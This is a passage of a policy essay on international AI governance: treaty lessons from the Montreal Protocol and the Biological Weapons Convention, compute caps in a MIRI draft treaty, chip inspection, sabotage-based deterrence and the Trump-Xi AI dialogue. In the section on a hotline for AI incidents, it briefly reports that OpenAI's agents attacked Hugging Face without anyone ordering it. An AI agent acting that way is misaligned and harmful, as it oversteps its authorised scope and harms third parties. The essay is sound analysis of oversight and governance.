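The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had to solve this last problem. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. A country outside the treaty could keep using CFCs, benefit from everyone else's cuts, and win business from factories that had to switch to more expensive substitutes.

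The negotiators therefore restricted trade with non-members. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990, and over the next few years they also stopped selling CFCs to them and importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose, using invented numbers, that switching to substitutes costs a country 4 units. Without trade limits, a country that stays out avoids that cost and gains 0.2 units of business for each member. With the limits, it still avoids the cost, but it gains no business and loses 0.5 units of trade for each member.

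| Countries already in | Gain from staying out, without trade limits | Gain from staying out, with trade limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | −6 |

Trade limits against non-members make staying out of the treaty less attractive as it grows, whereas it would otherwise become more attractive. Once eight countries have joined, every other country does better by joining too, but the first eight still need some other reason to join. The Montreal Protocol reduced their risk by taking effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it.

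Trade limits were only part of why countries joined the Montreal Protocol. Large chemical companies had substitutes for CFCs to sell, and from 1990 richer members paid into a fund that helped developing countries switch. The fund's first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991, and India and South Korea in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

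Restricting trade in AI chips could push countries to join, as restricting trade in CFCs did, because nearly every country that wants advanced AI has to buy the chips from a few suppliers. Scher and his co-authors would let only members own or make these chips in large numbers. But this would put much less pressure on China, which makes its own chips, than on a country that has to import them. The United States and China would have to join for other reasons, as the first eight countries do in the example. Once both had joined, they could refuse chips to almost every other country.

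The Protocol also survived cheating that would ruin an AI treaty. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again. Several years of cheating slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but a few months of cheating on an AI treaty might be enough to finish a dangerous system.

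### How the Soviet Union cheated on germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, was building a huge secret weapons programme at about the time it ratified the treaty. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer and employed tens of thousands of people.

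In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the treaty gave them no right to visit the plant. They could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

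Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat and later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had given up their own germ weapons. The Americans had done so, but the treaty gave the Soviet Union no way to check. In an assurance game, even a sincere promise does little to reassure a suspicious rival who cannot check it.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that its members rely on a review conference every five years and on non-binding confidence-building measures. Inspecting AI should be easier in one respect, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, while a germ laboratory can look like a vaccine factory.

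### The treaty drafted at MIRI

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide limit on computing power, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The 2025 draft by Scher and his co-authors is much more detailed. It has fifteen articles, and the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. Scher and his co-authors offer their numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

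The draft limits training by counting FLOP, or floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a computer performs.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer hands over its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
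| Further training, above 10²³, of models that predate the treaty | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the permitted maximum, and by the middle of 2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that maximum. Under the limits, people could keep using those models but could not improve them much. Scher and his co-authors would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous system needs.

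### Finding the chips

Under the draft, companies could keep their chips, but any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a registered building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s sold for about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Governments would register these groups of chips within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

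A limit of 16 chips makes sense given how long a hidden group would take to train a forbidden model. The next table uses the speeds assumed in the draft. Its third column is based on the assumption that the dangerous system needs 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the permitted maximum.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Hard to hide, because of their size and power use |
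| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Intelligence services could probably find them |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Poor |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Poorer still |

The largest groups of chips could do the most harm, but they are also the easiest to find. Mid-sized groups are more worrying. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If just 10,000 of them escaped registration and ended up in one place, they could train the dangerous system in four months. The 120-day deadline also looks optimistic, because the smallest groups are expected to remain unregistered until the second year, according to an appendix to the draft. That delay is tolerable, since 16 chips would take two years to train even a forbidden model.

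New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest patterns. China's chip industry is a growing exception, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

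Inspectors would also have to check what registered chips are doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could hinder training by allowing only slow cables. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see if the results match, and switch off any chips they could not monitor. Checks built into the chips might eventually replace some of the visits, but Scher and his co-authors expect secure versions to take another two to five years.

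Part of the draft, which was written for the AI of 2025, is now out of date. Scher and his co-authors could then say that existing models did not obviously do enough AI research to matter, so policing training was enough. They warned that if models could do much of the research, inspectors would also have to police how people use finished models, which is harder and more intrusive. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that models are already doing much of the research. A government signing the draft today would leave its companies free to run models that help find cheaper ways of training the next ones, unless inspectors could tell that work apart from ordinary programming.

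### Policing research

The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, let developers spread training across many small sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

Scher and his co-authors think this is enforceable because few people do frontier research. They estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred matter most. Governments could interview these people, track their jobs, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Anyone who reported a secret project would get protection and, if necessary, asylum.

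The inspection scheme is weakest at detecting small projects. Satellites can detect the heat from a data centre, but not three people working on an idea with ordinary computers. The draft's protection for informants may be its best answer, since a defector exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, when satellites had not. But a secret AI project could involve far fewer people than Biopreparat did, and so have far fewer potential defectors.

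### Responding to violations

Under the draft, a country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the explanation was inadequate, inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But every visit would need the unanimous consent of the Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of itself, as the Soviet Union could block action over its germ weapons.

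The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. If one member demands an inspection, it goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council vote to stop it. The two powers might never accept that for their own data centres, but they could agree to treat refusing an inspection as a violation, which would at least discourage vetoes.

After diplomacy and sanctions, the draft allows "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate strike. Yudkowsky had similarly argued in Time magazine in 2023 that countries should be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The threat is credible against a small state with one large data centre. It is much less credible between two countries with nuclear weapons, whose compliance matters most.

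A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making machinery. A government that left in order to build superintelligence would ignore this requirement, as North Korea ignored international pressure after abandoning the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and his co-authors therefore mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips. If these worked, a country could be stopped from using its chips after it left, but few generals would want a rival to have that control over their own data centres.

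### When a limit on computing power expires

Even if every member obeyed, a fixed limit would not last for ever. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given system needs, so the dangerous system gradually comes within the permitted amount. If the limit is *M* times below what the system needs today, and that need halves every *h* months, the limit lasts

*h × log₂ M months*

| The need halves every | Limit 100 times below the need | Limit 1,000 times below the need |
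|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 12 months | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 24 months | 13.3 years | 19.9 years |

If the need halves every eight months, as in the top row, setting the limit ten times lower adds only 2.2 years. Slowing research so that the need halves every 24 months makes either limit last three times as long. This is the best argument for restricting research, even though such restrictions are hard to enforce.

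Scher and colleagues take their rate of progress from a 2024 study by Ho and co-authors, which found that the computing power needed for a given result falls about threefold each year, or by half every seven and a half months. At that rate, a limit set at one-hundredth of the computing power a result now requires would last 4.2 years. The study's range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the limit could last from 2.8 to 7.8 years.

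Progress is also uneven. According to the study, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing power by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4.

The study also used data from before AI did much AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but this estimate measures capability, not computing power, so it gives no direct figure for *h*. If algorithms alone were now improving twice as fast as in the 2024 study, the limit would last about two years.

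Governments could keep lowering the limit, and the draft lets the head of its technical body lower it immediately for 30 days. The 16-chip threshold would also have to fall to keep pace with threefold yearly progress, reaching a single chip after two and a half years. After about seven years, one H100 running for a year could train a system that needs 10²⁶ operations today, which would make inspecting data centres pointless.

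Yudkowsky's claim that restraint only delays is therefore correct for a limit on chips while research continues. But the length of the delay matters. In the example of the three developers, the alignment work needed 40 months. A limit that lasts 4.4 years, or 53 months, would allow enough time for that work, but a two-year limit would not. Slowing research to a third of its present pace would extend the delay to 13 years, without the "complete severe halts" that Yudkowsky named. His institute's draft treaty aims to hold off superintelligence for decades if necessary, which strongly suggests that people there think delay is worth having.

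### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think governments will restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to attacks on data centres if necessary. Each state would expect this and hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang dismiss a moratorium as toothless, but they don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

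Rival states could hold each other back by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. This avoids the hardest part of making a treaty, which is getting both sides to sign, and relies on something states already do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, and suggests that such a standoff may be the default. It would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and had the means to stop it.

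Threatening to attack a rival's AI project deters the rival only if it knows what would trigger the attack, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that AI offers no clear trigger. Hendrycks has suggested using the start of fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems as the trigger. He expects this research would take months and be visible from outside. But companies are handing research to AI gradually, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. By the time research is fully automated, a rival might have very little time left to act.

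Spies may also misread what they see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and Washington concluding that it is about to build superintelligence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival has a dangerous secret project. Suppose also that intelligence services would detect a real project nine times in ten, but would raise a false alarm one time in ten when no project existed. Only 32 per cent of alarms would then be real, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

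A country can also underestimate a rival's progress, because the rival can advance through better algorithms without building anything that a satellite could see. Officials in Washington admitted that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised them in January 2025. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats this problem as one of the main limits of the nuclear analogy, since rivals may not recognise the critical threshold before one of them crosses it.

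Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. In war games about AI, American and Chinese players often slowed each other's projects through sabotage without stopping them.

That objection is serious if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, but less so if the aim is to gain time. If each side's sabotage cut the other's rate of progress by a quarter, a system that was 24 months away would arrive after 32. Those eight months are more than any one company could gain by pausing alone. But the sabotage could also start a war, and Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* warns of confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis.

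*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues in reply that powerful states will treat a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their existence, whatever anyone recommends. Russia, for instance, would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. On this view, governments cannot avoid a standoff and can choose only whether it has rules. That may be right, but it supports agreeing on rules rather than relying on threats alone.

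*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adopts the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that deterrence requires credible restraint as well as a credible threat. A government that expects sabotage even if it holds back has no reason to hold back. Inspections could help by showing that the side making the threat is not racing ahead itself.

MIRI recommends moving the trigger much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe. Deterrence would then closely resemble the draft treaty, whose Protective Actions are threatened sabotage with an agreed trigger and inspectors to check for false alarms. It would also have the same time limit as the treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any standoff based on sabotage to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will eventually make dangerous projects too small to find.

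### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 25 September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

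A hotline for AI incidents could be useful to rival states, although it wouldn't slow their AI development. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, nobody had ordered the attack. If a similar swarm of agents got into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would urgently want to know whether it was an accident, and a quick, believable explanation might prevent retaliation.

The Trump-Xi summit produced no limit on AI development. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Xi called for AI to stay under human control, which sounds more cautious but does not commit China to slowing down.

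American policy still favours racing. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably doubt that Washington wanted a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues believe that China is not yet racing. If they are right, American policy may be able to prevent a race as well as provoke one.

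The American statement called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese one called them an "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the American term. Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas the MIRI draft uses it to mean an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Anyone negotiating a ban on superintelligence would have to agree on which definition to use.

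Scher and his co-authors sketch a six-stage path to their treaty. It starts with joint declarations and shared information, goes on to secure channels and advance notice of large training runs, and reaches limits on training only in the third stage. The September agreement contains pieces of the first two. Advance notice would be a sensible next step, because it would give each side some practice in checking what the other tells it, without requiring either to slow down.

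### What a ban in one country would displace

Some American lawmakers would restrict AI development without waiting for China. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. According to the magazine Reason, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason thinks the definition would cover systems people already use.

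The ban would stop every American company, so its effect on when a dangerous AI system is built would depend on Chinese developers. Suppose that without the ban an American company would build the system in 24 months and a Chinese company would build it seven months later. Because the ban has no fixed end, any change in the speed of Chinese development would last until a Chinese company built the system.

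| Effect of the ban on Chinese developers | They finish at month | World's date |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter slower | 41 | 17 months later |
| No effect | 31 | 7 months later |
| A quarter faster | 25 | 1 month later |
| 40 per cent faster | 22 | 2 months earlier |

Which row applies depends on whether displacement speeds Chinese developers up more than the lack of new American models slows them down. The chips matter most because the United States has roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China, so if a tenth of the American stock reached China, Chinese capacity would rise by about 70 per cent. By the rough square-root rule used earlier, Chinese research would then go about 30 per cent faster, which would cancel the seven-month gain.

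A ban might achieve nothing without strict controls on selling or moving idle chips. With those controls, it would probably gain at least several months. Researchers and investors might also move to friendly countries such as Britain or Canada. Those countries would be slower to build rival projects, but might eventually do so if they had no similar law.

Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Under this ban, American companies could keep selling and gradually improving their products, so fewer customers and staff would have reason to leave. But only evaluators inside the companies could check compliance.

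An American ban might also persuade China to hold back if the two governments are in an assurance game, but it would give China the lead if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Congress could avoid guessing which is true by passing the ban now and having it take effect only when China adopts an equivalent law and admits inspectors. The Montreal Protocol similarly took effect only after enough countries had ratified it. China could pass a conditional ban too, and neither country would risk stopping alone.
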